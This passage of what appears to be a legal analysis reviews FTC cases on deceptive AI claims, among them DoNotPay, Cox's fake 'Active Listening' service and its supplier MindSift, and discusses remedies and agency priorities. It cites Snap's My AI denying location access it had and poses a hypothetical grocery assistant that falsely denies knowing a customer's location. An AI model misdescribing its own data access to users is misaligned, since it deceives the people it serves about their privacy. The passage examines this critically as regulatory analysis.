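The FTC ordered DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to email everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not claim that its service performs like a lawyer or another professional unless it has reliable evidence, such as tests by qualified people. This restriction applies to any claim, express or implied, that it makes in connection with advertising or selling the service. The order would probably cover a chatbot that exaggerates its abilities to someone deciding whether to subscribe, but it is less clear that it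 covers the same exaggeration to an existing subscriber. The order lasts 20 years, so DoNotPay could still become a test case.

### Cox Media Group and the microphones that weren't listening

Snap had given its chatbot, My AI, location data, but the chatbot generated replies denying that it had any. Cox Media Group, by contrast, told its customers that it had data it never collected.

In 2023, Cox began selling small businesses a marketing service called Active Listening. Cox claimed on its website that phones and other devices pick up conversations, that AI could identify people who were about to buy something, and that a business could then advertise to those within 10 or 20 miles. The FTC brought a case, *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, alleging that the service used no voice data. According to the FTC, Cox was reselling lists of email addresses from data brokers at a large markup,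 and only a fraction of the people on them lived near the business that had paid.

DLA Piper (2026) points out that the customers Cox allegedly deceived were businesses, not the people whose conversations it claimed to overhear. So a false statement about personal data can be deceptive even if the people it concerns never hear it.

When some businesses asked whether the service was legal, Cox replied that people had "opted in" by accepting the terms of their apps and devices. The FTC said that clicking through mandatory terms isn't opt-in consent to such an invasive use of voice recordings from people's homes. It added that collecting the recordings on that basis would have broken the law if the service had worked as advertised. An assistant that tells a user "you agreed to this when you signed up" could be making a false statement about consent, at least where the data is as sensitive as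 voice recordings from the home.

#### The supplier that wrote the sales pitch

Cox had bought Active Listening from a smaller company, MindSift, which let Cox sell the service under the Cox name. MindSift also supplied much of the sales pitch. According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of MindSift LLC*, MindSift encouraged Cox to ask customers "Where do you want us to listen?" and wrote replies for Cox to send to those who had doubts.

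Because MindSift also sold the service directly, the FTC charged it with deceiving its own customers as well as with giving Cox the means and instrumentalities to deceive others. It brought the same two charges against a third company, 1010 Digital Works. Five months before announcing these cases in May 2026, the FTC had withdrawn its order against Rytr because it thought the means-and-instrumentalities doctrine didn't fit. Unlike Rytr, which supplied a tool that customers might use to write false sentences, MindSift supplied the sentences themselves.

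MindSift's position resembles the provider's in test case D, in which the grocery chain repeats a false description of where the customer's city data goes, although MindSift wrote sales copy and the provider wrote technical documentation. The MindSift case makes it more plausible that the FTC would pursue a provider whose false account of its own data handling reaches the public through a deployer.

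It also suggests that the grocery chain couldn't avoid liability by blaming the provider. The FTC charged Cox as well, without expressly alleging that Cox knew the service used no voice data. But Cox could have found out much more easily than the chain, because it was reselling the email lists.

Cox had to pay $880,000, and the two smaller firms $25,000 each. The FTC didn't explain the difference, which may reflect how much each company had earned or could afford rather than a view that the company facing the customer is more to blame than its supplier.

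The final orders date from 26 August 2026 and will last 20 years, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026). They prohibit the companies from misrepresenting how they collect and use voice data, including transcripts, or whether people have consented. The companies must also keep any complaints, tests or other evidence that contradict their claims for five years after last making those claims. A regulator investigating false denials by an assistant would want similar records, particularly to find out when the deployer learned of the problem.

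### Why the assistants' own words are missing

Regulators may have avoided generated statements mainly because it is easier to prove what an advertisement said. Every visitor to DoNotPay's website saw the same page, and the FTC could save a dated copy. DoNotPay had also promised the California State Bar in January 2022 to stop calling itself the world's first robot lawyer, but it continued to use the phrase. In Workado's case, the FTC could compare two percentages.

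A false denial by an assistant takes more work to pursue than a false claim on a company's home page, because much of the evidence is in the companies' own records. The company may also dispute that the assistant's answer was its statement, but it cannot plausibly disown its home page. An agency choosing among many possible cases will naturally prefer those about home pages. The absence of completed cases about generated self-descriptions is therefore weak evidence that such statements are lawful.

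States have begun to use assistants' statements in lawsuits where investigators could record them, as in Utah's suit against Snap and Pennsylvania's against Character Technologies. Neither case has produced a ruling on the use of these statements.

The completed cases are also settlements, so they don't establish that the law was broken. DoNotPay, Cox and Cox's two partners neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no judge weighed the evidence against them. A company, especially a small one, may settle because fighting would cost more than paying. A large provider accused over a sentence its model composed would have more money and more reason to contest the case. The Rytr order lasted a year, which shows that the agency may change its view of the law after a settlement.

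Authorities have held companies to their claims about AI products even when somebody else made the technology, as with DoNotPay, Workado, Presto and Cox. They have also acted against a supplier when it wrote the false claims itself. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and in none of them did authorities accuse the maker of a large general-purpose model.

#### What the sums mean

The largest judgments are poor evidence of how seriously regulators take false claims about AI. The FTC won an $18 million judgment against Air AI but suspended all but $50,000 of it because the defendants couldn't pay. Growth Cave claimed that its software would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of setting up and running an online course, but users allegedly had to upload their own advertisements, according to DLA Piper (2026). This claim was a small part of a case about false promises of income, bogus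 testimonials and credit repair, according to JD Supra's *FTC Settlement Targets Deceptive Business Opportunity and Credit Repair Scheme*.

The law also limits what the FTC can collect. For decades it relied on Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to recover money for deceived consumers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this section allows only injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something. In the Evolv case, Ferguson (2024) accepted in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the FTC therefore couldn't use Section 13(b) to refund what schools had already paid. He argued that it could still let them leave their contracts, since this only stopped Evolv from collecting future payments. Another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, thought that even the right to cancel went too far.

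The FTC has other ways to obtain money. It accused Air AI of breaking telemarketing and business opportunity rules, which carry financial remedies, and DoNotPay and Cox agreed to pay in settlements. An assistant that denies knowing a customer's location probably breaks no such rule. The first case of that kind might well end with an order to correct the assistant and no payment. But each later violation of the order could cost the company up to $53,088, and an assistant can repeat a false answer thousands of times a day.

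### What the FTC is willing to pursue now

The FTC's current leadership distinguishes between false claims about an AI product and harm that someone might do with it. Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the agency's consumer-protection bureau, drew this distinction in a speech giving his own views, not the agency's (Mufarrige, 2026, *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*). He argued that policing deception helps a new market grow, and cited the cases against Air AI and Workado. He criticised the original case against Rytr for condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

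The distinction roughly divides Operation AI Comply in two, with DoNotPay on one side and Rytr on the other.

A false self-description is the kind of case the FTC still pursues. When the grocery assistant says it has no access to the customer's location, it misdescribes the product and misleads the customer without anyone misusing it. A provider whose model merely followed the chain's prompt would fall into the category the FTC no longer pursues. Deployers are therefore more likely targets than providers, unless a provider writes the falsehood itself, as MindSift did.

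Mufarrige's views on privacy are less encouraging for the grocery customer. He described privacy as often a "secondary characteristic", meaning that people may choose a product for its price or function without thinking much about data. Privacy claims may then be less likely to be material. He cited research suggesting that people will give up personal information for small sums, but acknowledged that some companies advertise privacy as a central feature.

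This may be true of many products, but it's a poor guide to a customer who has just asked what information the app has. People's behaviour is also weak evidence of their preferences if companies have misinformed them. Someone who keeps using an app after hearing "I have no access to your location" hasn't shown that they would accept being tracked. According to work that Mufarrige himself cites, it is unclear whether people trade away their privacy through informed choices or because they lack information.

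The Cox settlement doesn't resolve this disagreement. Data was the whole selling point of Active Listening, so false claims about it were obviously material to the businesses that paid. The selling points of a grocery app are its recipes and opening hours, so it is less clear that a false claim about the underlying model would be material.

Children are the clearest exception to Mufarrige's caution, since he called protecting them online the agency's top privacy priority. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta Platforms, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI, which include both companies that train models and companies that put them in products. The orders are for a study and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. They ask how the companies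 evaluate and monitor possible harm to young users, and the answers could include whether anyone checks what the chatbots tell children about their data. Given these priorities, the agency is more likely to act against a chatbot that falsely tells a 14-year-old it doesn't know their location than against a grocery assistant that tells an adult the same thing.
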